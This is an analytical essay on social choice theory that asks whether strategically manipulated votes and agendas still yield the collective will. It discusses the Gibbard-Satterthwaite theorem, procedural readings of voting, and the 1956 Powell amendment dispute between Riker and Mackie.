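# Whether strategically manipulated outcomes still count as the collective will

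## How votes and agendas are manipulated, and why no voting rule prevents it

Social choice theory is the study of how groups reach decisions from the votes, preferences or judgements of their members. It began when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed, in eighteenth-century France, over how to choose among more than two candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern, mathematical form in 1951. Manipulation has been a concern of the subject from the start. A voter who understands the counting rule can sometimes get a result she prefers by voting for something other than her favourite, and a chair who decides what the group votes on can sometimes settle the result before anyone votes.

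Manipulation raises the question of whether a manipulated result counts as the collective will, meaning what a group, as distinct from its individual members, wants or has decided. On the procedural view, the collective will is whatever a suitable decision procedure produces, and the group has no preference of its own until it votes. Arrow's best-known result gives this view some support. As List explains in *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow proved that no method can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a coherent group ranking while meeting a short list of conditions that look hard to give up, such as that no single person dictates the outcome. Anyone who believes that a group preference exists before the vote has to say how to work it out from the members' preferences, and every method of doing so fails at least one of these conditions. The procedural view avoids this problem,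 but it seems to commit its holders to accepting every result of a sound procedure, including one that some of the voters, or the chair, engineered.

### Preferences and ballots

Whether a manipulated outcome still counts as the collective will depends partly on the distinction between preferences and ballots. A voter's preference is her actual ordering of the options from best to worst, and her ballot is what she hands in. A voting rule uses only the ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines it as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible combination of ballots. Under plurality rule, the most widely used, each ballot names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each ballot ranks all the options. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place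 none, and the option with the highest total wins.

A sincere ballot reports the voter's actual ranking or, if it has room for only one name, her actual favourite. Strategic voting means casting a ballot that departs from one's actual ranking in order to get a result one prefers. When people vote strategically, "whatever the procedure produces" can mean either the result of the ballots they cast or the result that sincere ballots would have produced. If the two results differ, someone who holds the procedural view has to choose which one counts as the collective will.

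### An election with a hundred voters

Take a hundred voters and three options, with these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes sincerely under plurality rule, A wins with 45 votes, against 30 for B and 25 for C. Yet 55 of the hundred voters rank A last. A would lose to both B and C by 55 to 45 in head-to-head votes, and B would beat C by 75 to 25. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Plurality rule can produce such a result without unusual numbers. Borda had noticed by 1784 that it can elect an option that loses every head-to-head vote, and List gives a version in which the three groups make up 34, 33 and 33 per cent of the electorate.

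Now suppose that the 25 supporters of C foresee this result. Their favourite is in third place and they prefer B to A, so they vote for B. B wins by 55 votes to 45, which all 25 prefer to a win for A. Sixteen of them would have been enough. They risk nothing by switching, because if too few of them do so, A wins, as would have happened anyway. The supporters of A cannot prevent this by voting differently, because B has a majority of the ballots.

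The group chose B if we go by the ballots people cast, but A if we go by the ballots they would have cast had they voted sincerely. A would have lost a majority vote against either of the other two options.

Laiho (2026), in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, calls a strategic vote "compromising" when the voter ranks an option above its place in their sincere preferences in order to get it elected. Most people have encountered this kind of strategic voting. In the 2000 American presidential election, many voters whose favourite was the third-party candidate Ralph Nader voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore.

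A voter can also bury a strong rival by ranking it below options she likes less, which lowers its score. Plurality ballots don't allow this, but the Borda count does. Laiho gives an example with three voters and four options, P, Q, R and S. Two voters rank them in that order, and the third ranks them Q, P, R, S. Sincere ballots give P eight points, Q seven, R three and S none, so P wins. But if the third voter swaps P and S on her ballot, P falls to six points, Q keeps its seven, and Q wins. She has a reason to put P last because ranking it second, as she sincerely would, gives it two points, enough to beat Q.

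The other voters can also vote strategically. If one of P's two supporters responds with the ballot P, R, S, Q, then Q drops to five points and P wins again with six. Two of the three ballots are now insincere, but the result is the same as if everyone had voted sincerely.

In the plurality example, strategic voting elected a Condorcet winner that would have lost under sincere voting. In the Borda example, before anyone responded to it, the third voter's ballot defeated P, which was the Condorcet winner because two of the three voters liked it best. These opposite effects are a reason to use the word "manipulation" without implying approval or disapproval. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, treats it as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences. Dowding and van Hees (2006), who think the practice is often good, point out in *In Praise of Manipulation*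 that the root sense of the word is skilful handling.

Agenda control, the other main form of manipulation, can work even when everyone votes sincerely. It is the power to choose which options a group votes on, and in what order or pairing. If the voters have the right mix of preferences, a chair with this power can even get the group to elect an option that every voter ranks below the same other option on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a group of three.

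### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Finding a better voting rule would not prevent manipulation like this. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and in the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it.

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences. Formally, let R be a voter's true ranking, R′ any other ranking she could submit, and b everyone else's ballots. The rule f is strategy-proof if, for every voter and every R, R′ and b, she likes the result f(R, b) at least as much as f(R′, b). Under such a rule, she can safely submit her true ranking without guessing how the others will vote.

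The theorem, in the form that List gives it, concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- Voters may submit any ranking of the options.
- The rule always produces exactly one winner.
- At least three different options can win, each of them under some combination of ballots.
- No voter is a dictator, that is, someone who always gets the option she likes best among those that can win.

No rule that meets all four conditions is strategy-proof. Plurality rule and the Borda count meet them once they have a tie-breaking rule, and so does nearly every rule that anyone has seriously proposed for choosing one option out of several.

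Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved only that, for each such rule, there is at least one combination of preferences at which at least one voter gains by misreporting. There may be many other combinations at which nobody does. If all the voters have the same favourite, for instance, then under any sensible rule sincere ballots elect it and no one has anything to gain, as Laiho notes. The theorem does not show how often the opportunity arises under a given rule.

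The theorem also concerns manipulation by a single voter. In the hundred-voter election, it took sixteen supporters of C together to change the result. The theorem still applies to plurality rule because one voter can change the result in other elections. If A, B and C have 45, 45 and 10 supporters, and ties go to A, one supporter of C can elect B by voting for B. Dowding and van Hees note that almost certainly no single Nader supporter could have changed who won the 2000 US presidential election. They add that a successful manipulator generally needs to know the other voters' preferences as well as how the rule works, which is difficult in a large electorate. Groups of like-minded voters are more realistic manipulators there, and they may not need to coordinate openly if each member assumes the others will reason the same way.

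### The idea of the proof

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) lists several ways to prove theorems of this kind, from induction to computer assistance. One that is fairly easy to explain in words is to look for a pivotal voter. This approach assumes that a rule is strategy-proof, accepts every ranking, always gives a single winner, and lets each of three or more options win under some combination of ballots. It then tries to find a dictator.

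Every strategy-proof voting rule has a property called monotonicity. If X wins, and some voters then change their ballots without moving X below any option they had ranked it above, X still wins. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) shows why by changing the ballots one voter at a time. If the winner switches from X to another option Y, a single voter's change caused the switch. If her new ballot ranks X above Y, a voter who really held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. If her new ballot ranks Y above X, her old ballot did too, so a voter who really held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. A strategy-proof rule permits neither gain, so X must remain the winner.

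It follows that an option wins whenever every voter ranks it first, a step that *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) also uses. Any option X wins under some combination of ballots. If every voter then moves X to the top, X still wins by monotonicity, however they reorder the options below it.

If every voter ranks X first and Y last, X wins. Suppose the voters then move Y to the top of their ballots, one voter at a time. By the end everyone ranks Y first, and Y wins. At some point, one voter's change must have switched the winner from X to Y. This is not a problem by itself, because an ordinary majority vote between two options also has a voter whose ballot completes the majority.

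The third option, Z, gives the pivotal voter more power than that. Suppose she puts X back on top and all the others move X down towards last place. By monotonicity, only Y could replace X as the winner. But Y cannot win if the ballots are arranged so that everyone ranks Z above Y. If Y did win, it would still win after every voter moved Z to the top, which is impossible because an option that everyone ranks first must win. So X still wins when the pivotal voter ranks it first and every other voter ranks it last. By monotonicity again, X wins whenever she ranks it first, whatever the others do.

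The same reasoning applies to every other option. Two voters can't hold this power over different options, because each might rank her own option first, and only one option can win. A single voter therefore holds this power over every option, which makes her the dictator.

### What escapes the theorem

Dropping one of the conditions can make a strategy-proof rule possible, but it has drawbacks. The simplest case is a choice between two options. A vote for the option one likes less can only help that option, so under majority rule nobody gains by casting one. Kenneth May also proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts all combinations of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to added support. But as Laiho observes, someone must first decide which two options the group votes on. In the hundred-voter election, B wins any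 pairing that includes it, but a vote between A and C elects C. Limiting the vote to two options therefore prevents strategic voting but gives whoever chooses them an opportunity to manipulate the outcome.

Another escape is to drop the assumption that voters may hold any ranking. Sometimes the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The hundred voters above fit this pattern, with the options ordered A, B, C. Plurality rule was still open to strategic voting there, so single-peaked preferences prevent it only under a suitable rule. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a family of rules based on the median voter's position is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. In the example, the median voter's favourite is B. How much this helps depends on whether the options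 have a natural order, and many sets of options have none.

A lottery can also prevent manipulation. Gibbard extended his result in 1977 to rules that use lotteries. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) summarises his finding that any strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that depend on one voter's ballot alone and rules under which only two options can win. If the rule must also never elect an option that everyone ranks below another, the only possibility left is to pick a dictator at random. Drawing one of the hundred ballots out of a hat and electing its first choice would be one way to do this. No voter would have a reason to misreport, and A would win with a probability of 45 per cent, B with 30 and C with 25.

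Changing the ballot format does not prevent manipulation. Gibbard's 1973 argument extends to procedures in which voters grade the options or tick all those they approve of. Unless the procedure has a dictator or only two possible outcomes, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how she expects others to vote.

### Borda's reply

Borda faced this objection two centuries before the theorem. He proposed his count to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and Condorcet and others objected that voters could misstate their rankings to get their way. Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men", a remark Dowding and van Hees take from Duncan Black's 1958 history of the subject. His reply concedes the critics' point. The count is supposed to measure what the group wants only if voters report what they think, and Borda didn't explain what the result is worth when some of them do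 not. His critics could treat this as a defect of his scheme, but Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that every rule that meets the theorem's conditions shares the problem, though some may be harder to manipulate than the Borda count.

The political scientist William Riker argued against the view that once a community has accepted a voting rule, whatever the rule produces is the people's will. As Dowding and van Hees present his argument, every voting rule is manipulable, so nobody can be sure that any given result was free of manipulation. Hence nobody can claim that the result represents the people's will, and election results are arbitrary.

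Riker's argument is too quick, because the theorem guarantees only that some combination of preferences gives someone an opportunity to manipulate the result. It does not show that anyone had that opportunity, or took it, in the election at hand. Riker also assumes that strategic ballots spoil a result. Someone who holds the procedural view can deny this, because the procedure is meant to count the ballots people cast, not to uncover the preferences behind them. She would then count B as the choice of the hundred voters. But forged ballots can be counted too, so she cannot accept every ballot on the same ground. She needs a way to tell which actions are part of the procedure and which violate it.

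## Deciding whether the manipulation was a move the rules allowed

Someone who holds the procedural view can defend a strategically won result with a short argument:

1. The collective will is whatever the group's decision procedure produces.
2. The group's decision procedure produced this result.
3. So this result is the collective will.

Voters' motives make no difference to this argument. It rests on the position that Riker attacked, which Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, calls a weak form of populism. Populism here is the view that elections express the will of the people, and this form is weak because its supporters admit that two voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences.

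The argument works only if "procedure" means the same thing in both premises, but it could mean at least three things. Let f be the voting rule, v the ballots people cast, and p the preferences they actually have.

- On the ballots-as-cast reading, the procedure is the rule applied to the ballots. The collective will is f(v).
- On the actual-preferences reading, the procedure is the rule applied to what the voters really prefer. The collective will is f(p), the result that sincere ballots would have produced.
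- On the fair-conduct reading, the procedure is the rule together with norms about how voters, candidates and chairs may behave. The collective will is f(v) if everyone kept to the norms. If someone broke them, the group has not properly carried out its procedure, and it may have no collective will on the matter yet.

### What each reading implies for the hundred voters

In the hundred-voter election, the 25 supporters of C voted for B to keep A out. The rule therefore picks B from the ballots as cast, f(v), but would pick A from the voters' actual preferences, f(p). The second premise of the argument is true of B's win if it refers to the ballots as cast, and false if it refers to actual preferences.

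On the fair-conduct reading, the answer depends on the group's norms for voting. In most public elections nobody expects voters to stick with a favourite who can't win, so B is the collective will. But suppose the hundred voters are a prize jury, and each has promised to name the entry she thinks best. Then the 25 broke a norm of the procedure, and B's win is not the jury's decision. A isn't the jury's decision either, because the jury never returned that result, so it would have to vote again.

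The philosopher John Rawls makes a similar point about the distribution of wealth in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Under what he calls pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the right result, and whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. In his example, gamblers make a series of fair bets, and the resulting distribution of money is fair, whoever ends up with it. But they must actually make the bets. Almost any distribution could have come about through fair bets, so if that possibility were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. The actual-preferences reading is less permissive, since it picks out one particular set of uncast ballots, but it still credits the group with a result that the group never reached.

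On the actual-preferences reading, the collective will is f(p), so it exists before anyone votes and the ballots are only evidence of it. Rawls's example of this structure is a criminal trial, where the defendant is guilty or innocent before the trial begins and even a properly conducted trial can reach the wrong verdict. An opinion survey is similar, because its purpose is to find out what people think. But treating elections this way means giving up the procedural view, which holds that the group has no preference until it votes.

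Deciding what to include in p is also difficult. Dowding observes that few ballots list the person a voter would most like to see in office, and writing in a name is unlikely to get that person elected. If we count all of a voter's preferences, nearly everyone votes strategically nearly every time. To avoid this, a defender of the actual-preferences reading has to limit p to the options on the ballot. She then accepts that a vote can express what people want given who is standing, so she needs a reason to deny that it can also express what they want given who has a chance of winning.

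Dowding compares strategic voting to haggling over a house. The seller asks for £320,000 but would take £280,000. The buyer offers £260,000 but would pay £300,000. They settle on £290,000. Both misstated what they would accept, but they still agreed on a price. Dowding asks why such manipulation should be acceptable in a market but not in a democracy. He also accepts that some bargains are unfair, and that we need to look at the conditions in which people made them. One could add that if the seller had forged the deeds, there would be no valid sale, so the question of its fairness would not arise. Voting needs a similar distinction between manipulation the rules allow and manipulation that invalidates the result.

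### A test for sorting moves from violations

In poker, a player who bets heavily on a weak hand deceives her opponents, and they have no complaint. Lee, in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, quotes the business writer Albert Carr as calling it "right and proper" to bluff a friend out of the winnings from a good hand. A player who marks the backs of the cards also deceives her opponents, but she is cheating, because she can see hands that the rules entitle the others to keep hidden. The bluffer is allowed to bet on any hand she likes, as every player is, and her opponents remain free to call the bet.

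This suggests two questions to ask about any act that helped to produce a result:

- Did the person use only the powers and freedoms that the rules give to someone in her position?
- Did she leave everyone else's powers, and the method of counting, as the rules set them?

The act was a move within the procedure if the answer to both questions is yes, and a violation if either answer is no. If the written rules don't cover the act, the test on the fair-conduct reading is whether the members generally understood that anyone in that position was free to do it.

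A strategic ballot is clearly within the rules. Each of the 25 supporters of C cast one ballot and could name any option, and nobody else lost a vote. Whether such a ballot is dishonest is a separate question. Some procedures rely on strategic behaviour. Rawls describes dividing a cake by having one person cut it and take the last slice. That person cuts equal slices because he expects the others to take any larger ones.

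A chair who manipulates a vote by using the powers of her office also acts within the rules. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, give the example of a chair who expects to lose a vote and postpones it until she has a better chance. This is allowed if the standing orders let her set the timetable. But if they require a vote on every motion at the meeting where a member proposes it, she has broken them and taken away the other members' power to decide.

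Vote trading and bribery are hard to distinguish. In a vote trade, two legislators each promise to support the other's bill. In a bribe, a voter promises her support for money. In both cases the voter casts a genuine ballot, officials count it correctly, and she gets something she wants in return. One difference is that a trader gives up a vote on one bill for each vote she gains on another, whereas a rich briber can collect many votes and keep her own. But controlling many votes doesn't seem to be a violation in itself, since few people would say a party leader breaks the rules when her followers vote as she asks. Bribery usually counts as a violation because the rules expressly forbid it. Where they don't, its status depends on what the members understood to be allowed, and a bribed majority would count like any other under the ballots-as-cast reading.

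A lie about a poll can change a result without any ballot tampering. Suppose that before the hundred voters vote, C's supporters publish an invented poll that puts B in third place. B's 30 supporters prefer C to A, so they vote for C to stop A. C wins by 55 votes to 45, though 21 of them switching would have been enough. Everyone cast her own ballot, and the count was correct. Yet 75 of the hundred voters prefer B to C, and B's supporters abandoned B only because of the lie. The voting rule doesn't cover what people may say beforehand, so C is the collective will on the ballots-as-cast reading but not on the fair-conduct reading, unless the group's members expect one another to invent polls.

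Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, does not change even the voters' beliefs. Suppose four Green supporters and five Blue supporters elect three representatives from districts of three voters each. If the map puts two Greens and one Blue in each of two districts, and three Blues in the third, the Greens win two of the three seats with four of the nine votes. If the law lets the Greens draw the map without limits, they have used a legal power, but if it forbids partisan maps, they have broken the rules. In a middle case, the law does not expressly ban partisan maps, but everyone understood that the map was to be redrawn to keep districts equal in population as people moved. The fair-conduct reading can treat a map that serves another purpose as a violation, but the ballots-as-cast reading cannot.

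No reading of the rules allows forged or duplicate ballots. The rule f takes one ballot from each eligible voter, so a forged ballot, which no eligible voter cast, was never part of v, even if an official counted it by mistake. Someone who holds the procedural view can therefore reject forged ballots and still accept strategic ones, which differ from sincere ballots only in the voter's reasons for casting them. Forged comments in a public consultation are harder to deal with, because there is usually no list of people entitled to comment once each.

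Changing the rule midway fails for a related reason. Suppose B wins by 55 votes to 45, and the chair then announces that an option needs 60 votes to replace A, the current policy. A stays, but the rule under which people voted did not produce that result. The book chapter *Rules and Justice* separates justice within rules, which is about how people should behave under the rules they have, from justice among rules, which is about which rules are better. The chair may be right that 60 votes is the better threshold, but that is a reason to change the rule before the next vote, using the group's method for amending its rules, and not to apply the new threshold to ballots already cast.

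### Dowding and Oprea on manipulative influence

The sorting test classifies an act by whether it was part of the procedure. Dowding and Oprea ask instead whether one person has manipulated another. They use "manipulation" in a narrower and more critical sense than the neutral one social choice theorists prefer. In this sense, manipulation always counts against an act to some extent, although other considerations can outweigh it.

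They start with influence by communication, where one person gives another a reason to believe or do something. Such influence is free of manipulation if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- Suitable Reasons: the speaker regards the reasons she gives as real reasons for the belief or choice she is recommending.
- Testimonial Honesty: the speaker intends to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide information that bears on her intentions.

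The reasons need not be decisive for the speaker herself. A teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer over a large manufacturer's, as long as she thinks her reasons are good ones for someone who drinks. The reasons also need not actually be good, so someone who passes on a weak argument she sincerely believes is not manipulating anyone.

A politician who cites a cold winter as evidence against global warming, knowing that it is poor evidence, fails the Suitable Reasons condition. If he claims that scientists disagree about global warming, knowing that this is false, he fails Testimonial Honesty. Dowding and Oprea contrast this with a letter in which the British tax office truthfully told people who were late with their taxes that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. The letter increased the payment rate by 4.5 per cent. They think it could well meet both conditions, provided the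 officials behind it believed the figure and regarded it as a reason to pay.

The supporters of C who invented the poll plainly fail Testimonial Honesty, but those who repeated it in good faith do not. Dowding and Oprea hold that when people sincerely pass on false information, only the person who made it up has manipulated anyone, and that person may have manipulated everyone in the chain.

Dowding and Oprea use the term "situational influence" for arranging another person's circumstances without giving an evident reason, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. They regard such influence as manipulative when it is undisclosed, because someone who discloses nothing cannot be intending to inform, but they think the degree of manipulation varies widely. To judge the degree, they imagine what the person responsible would have to say to disclose the influence honestly. A cafeteria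 could say without embarrassment that it put the healthy food there because it wants people to eat it, but a supermarket would find it more awkward to admit that it had sold its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. They also ask how the people influenced would react to the disclosure, and think that those who agree with the reasons are unlikely to feel manipulated.

Dowding and Oprea extend this account to influence that changes an outcome without changing anyone's behaviour, as when a chair chooses the order of a series of votes or a party redraws the districts. They treat both as situational influence and apply the same disclosure test. A party that had gerrymandered would have to tell voters that it had packed its opponents' supporters into a few districts to make its own seats safe. Dowding and Oprea think no party is likely to say so, and take this as a sign of serious manipulation.

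The test suits cafeterias better than electoral maps, because a diner who learns why the salad is at eye level can still choose the chips, while a voter who learns why her district has an odd shape still has to vote in it. A party that openly announces it drew the map to win more seats, and sincerely thinks this is a good reason, seems to meet both conditions. Dowding and Oprea could reply that voters on the other side would still feel manipulated. But the map gives the party the same number of seats whether or not it makes the announcement, so concealment can't be the main thing wrong with the map.

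The two tests can therefore give different results for the same act. A chair who postpones a vote and conceals her reason has manipulated the members in Dowding and Oprea's sense, though she may have acted within her powers. Someone who stuffs a ballot box in full view conceals nothing, but the procedure does not allow the extra ballots. Manipulation of the voters does not by itself show that the result isn't the collective will. On the fair-conduct reading, it is a reason to check whether the manipulator also broke a norm the group had accepted.

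### Two objections to a strict procedural view

A strict proceduralist adopts the ballots-as-cast reading and excludes an act only if the written rules exclude it. One objection is that written rules leave much uncovered, and participants often have their own understanding of what is allowed. The Philosophers' Magazine's *honour among thieves* gives an example from a poker room. Mountain Mike held four twos and called his opponent's last bet. The opponent, The-G, announced that he had four aces, which would have won. Mike threw his cards away face down. The-G then turned over a seven and a six, a losing hand.

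Under the official rule, a hand ends only when a player folds or both players show their cards. Mike threw his cards away, which counted as folding, so The-G won. But poker players generally understand that bluffing is over once someone calls the last bet. The article sides with Mike because it holds that the understanding among the players matters more than the rule the casino enforces. The invented poll raises the same problem for a vote, since the written rules may allow something that hardly any member thought she was agreeing to.

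Dowding and van Hees describe voting mechanisms as games, but that doesn't show that bluffing is allowed in a vote. *Of Dice and Men*, which criticises Carr's comparison of business with poker, points out that only some games include bluffing. Whether it was allowed in a particular vote depends on what the group understood about that vote.

The strict proceduralist can reply that this makes unwritten norms a bad guide. They are vague, and the losing side has an incentive to invent one after the count. Some members may also know them much better than others. City Ethics, a website on local government ethics, quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin, who thought that manipulators typically rely on "shared and settled rules" that the other group does not understand. If long-serving committee members all know that the chair delays votes she would lose, but newcomers don't, it is hard to say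 that the committee as a whole has accepted the practice. The strict proceduralist avoids such disputes by allowing whatever the written rules don't forbid. Members who dislike the result can change the rules for next time. If the rules are unclear, an electoral court or a vote of the members can interpret them, and that ruling is also a product of the procedure.

This is a good argument for having officials enforce the written rules, but it is less convincing as an account of what the group decided. A casino may have to let The-G keep the chips because its staff cannot investigate what every player had in mind. It doesn't follow that he won the game the players had agreed to play. Likewise, an electoral official might have no grounds for overturning C's win after the invented poll, but the losers could still deny that the group had chosen C.

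The other objection is that anyone who excludes cheating is already judging the result partly by whether people reached it fairly. Rawls does this openly. In his gambling example, the final distribution is fair only if the bets were fair, the gamblers made them voluntarily and nobody cheated. The objector says we should then also ask whether strategic voting and agenda control are fair.

The strict proceduralist can reply that she needs no view about fairness to exclude a forged ballot, because it isn't an input to the rule, just as knocking the opponent's king off the board isn't checkmate. This reply also covers duplicate ballots and rules that change midway. It doesn't cover bribery or invented polls, because there the ballots are genuine and the count is correct. For those she has to point to a written ban or accept the result. She must then say that the same bribed majority may or may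 not express the collective will, depending on whether the country has a law against bribery. She can accept this too, since whether two people are married also depends on the law of the country they live in.

A proceduralist still has to say which procedures are suitable. A rule that lets the richest member decide everything also produces outcomes, but almost nobody would call them the will of the group. She would presumably reject this rule because it doesn't give members a fair say. She can admit this and still keep the procedural view. Rawls's pure procedural justice has a standard for judging the procedure but no separate standard for judging the result. She can likewise use fairness to choose the rules without asking whether A or B would have been the better winner.

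The strict version is harder to maintain if fairness is the reason the procedure has authority over its members. It would then be odd to ignore fairness whenever someone finds an act that the rule-makers forgot to forbid. The purpose of the procedure can help fill such gaps. In *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, Hemmingsen (2020) interprets the formal rules of a game in light of its ethos, the shared sense of what the game is for. He argues that the only point of professional games of pure chance is to win the prize, so tricking the judge into believing one has followed the rules can count as part of the game. People who vote together usually do so to settle what they will do as a group. Inventing a poll may help one side win, but it does not serve that purpose.

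## Finding out whether manipulation changed the result

On the actual-preferences reading, whether a result is the collective will depends on whether sincere ballots would have produced it, even if every move behind it was within the rules. This was easy to work out in the hundred-voter election because a table listed everyone's preferences, but nobody has such a table for a real vote. William Riker thought that without this knowledge, we can't claim that any vote reveals what the people want.

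### Riker's argument from undetected manipulation

Dowding separates two arguments in Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). One starts from Arrow's theorem. Different reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and we have no independent way to identify the correct winner, so we can't tell which rule to trust. Riker concluded that no result is the one true expression of what the people want. This argument doesn't depend on manipulation, and would apply even if everyone knew that every voter was sincere.

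It does not refute the weak form of populism, whose supporters never said that their rule was the only correct one. Riker's other argument is meant for them:

1. People can manipulate any voting rule, by strategic voting or by controlling the agenda.
2. They often do so, and usually nobody can detect it.
3. So nobody can tell whether a given result is the one that sincere voting would have produced.
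4. A result reveals the people's will only if somebody can tell this.
5. So no result reveals the people's will.

The argument also applies to honest results. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, Riker wrote that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

The political theorist Gerry Mackie accuses Riker of a simple fallacy, concluding that we can never be sure whether a result was manipulated from the fact that we sometimes can't be. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, but doesn't think Riker's main claim depends on it. Econlib calls the mistake the "Mathematician's Fallacy" because it treats anything short of proof as no evidence at all. These critics seem right about step 3. Riker could claim instead that we often can't tell, but his conclusion would then depend on how common manipulation is and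 how well we can detect it.

Mackie also argues, in Dowding's account, that Riker's position undermines itself. A chair who wants to manipulate an agenda needs a good idea of what the voters prefer. If she can find this out, their preferences are not as hidden as Riker says. This is a fair point, although a chair may learn things in private conversations that outsiders never hear.

Riker and his followers cited historical cases to support the claim that manipulation is everywhere. Their critics count only about a dozen cases from nearly 3,000 years of politics, and Mackie disputes each one in *Democracy Defended* (2003). One of the most closely studied is a US House of Representatives vote on school construction.

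### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House considered a bill to give states federal money for building schools. The Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but much of the South still had them. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat who represented Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to places that defied the ruling. That March, The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* predicted that the amendment would probably end the chances of federal aid, because Southern senators would block the amended bill.

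On 5 July the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). It then rejected the amended bill by 224 votes to 194, so the bill did not reach the Senate.

Riker explained this by dividing the House into three blocs. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) says that, in his account, Republicans opposed federal aid but favoured integration, while Northern Democrats wanted the amended bill but would accept the original. Riker's Southern Democrats wanted the aid without the integration condition.

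| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

Any two of these blocs together made a majority, so one majority preferred the original bill to no bill, another preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred no bill to the amended bill. This is a majority cycle, in which no option beats all the others. The House voted on the amendment first and then on whether to pass the result. The amendment passed and the bill then failed, as would have happened if everyone voted sincerely. Without the amendment, the original bill would have passed the House.

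On this account, everyone voted sincerely. The Northern Democrats could have saved the original bill by voting against an amendment they liked, but they didn't. The actual-preferences reading therefore gives no reason to reject the result. If manipulation changed the result, it did so by putting the amendment on the agenda.

However, other preferences would have produced the same votes. In *Assuming irrational actors*, Mackie (2003) explains that Riker's first version of the story left open the possibility that opponents of school aid had voted strategically. The Republicans might have liked the amended bill even less than the original, and voted for the amendment only to sink the bill. The education magazine Kappan describes such members, typically fiscally conservative Northern Republicans, who knew that a civil rights amendment would doom a school-aid bill. Or the Southern Democrats might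 have opposed federal aid even without Powell's condition. Each change to Riker's table gives a different answer about what the manipulation did.

| Change to Riker's table | What majorities preferred | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | A cycle, with no option beating both others | The amendment defeated the original bill, though everyone voted sincerely |
| Republicans preferred the original bill to the amended one | The original bill to both others | Insincere Republican votes defeated the Condorcet winner |
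| Southern Democrats preferred no bill to the original one | No bill to both others | None, because the original bill would have failed too |

All three possibilities lead to the same two votes, with the amendment passing and the bill failing, so we can't tell from the roll calls alone which is true.

### The dispute over the Southern Democrats

Most of the later argument has been about the last possibility. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins 2006) reports that several critics, including Mackie, doubt that most Southern Democrats backed the bill before Powell amended it. Since 418 members voted on the final bill, a majority was 210. If the 194 who supported the amended bill would also have accepted the original, Riker needs only sixteen more supporters from among those who voted no.

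Mackie also objects to a later version of Riker's story, in which Riker dropped the claim about a cycle and revised his estimates of what members wanted. Riker then had to explain why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation had not voted strategically against the amendment. He answered that their constituents, whose preferences Mackie calls irrational in summarizing the argument, had constrained them. But when the same issues came to a vote in 1957, the same members did vote strategically against the desegregation amendment. Mackie thinks this destroys Riker's later version.

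The 1957 vote shows that these members were not permanently bound to vote as they had in 1956. It is weaker evidence that they could safely have voted differently in July 1956, four months before an election. By 1957 they had also seen a school-aid bill fail, and may have learned from it. But their behaviour in 1956 is easy to explain if they expected the bill to fail with or without the amendment, since they would then have lost nothing by voting for an amendment they believed in.

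Better evidence has come from the papers of former party leaders. Before important votes, leaders privately ask their own members how they intend to vote. These polls, known as whip counts, usually sort members into "yes", "leaning yes", "undecided", "leaning no" and "no" (Evans 2011, *Growing the Vote*). As Finocchiaro and Jenkins report, Evans and colleagues found in 2003 that many Southern Democrats had been recorded as "yes" or "leaning yes" for a straight vote on the school bill, enough for it to have passed easily.

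This is better evidence than a speech or a roll call, because the leaders gathered it privately before the vote and asked about the unamended bill, but it isn't conclusive. Evans notes that the Democrats tended to word the question so that "yes" meant agreeing with the leadership, and some members may have found it easier to say yes to a colleague than to vote yes in public. Still, the critics now have to explain why so many of these answers were misleading. On the present evidence, Riker was probably right that the original bill had a majority in the House.

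If so, the case supports Riker's premise that manipulation can change a result, but weakens his premise that such manipulation is impossible to detect. Nobody could prove the manipulation in 1956, but researchers detected it nearly fifty years later from documents that the party had kept private at the time.

### How researchers infer preferences from votes

Political scientists call an amendment a killer if adding it makes a bill fail that would otherwise have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that researchers can rarely check whether the original bill would have passed, because the House usually votes on a bill only after amending it. The one exception they know of is a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, which was killed by a racial amendment two months before the original version came to a vote. In other cases, researchers have to work out what members would have done.

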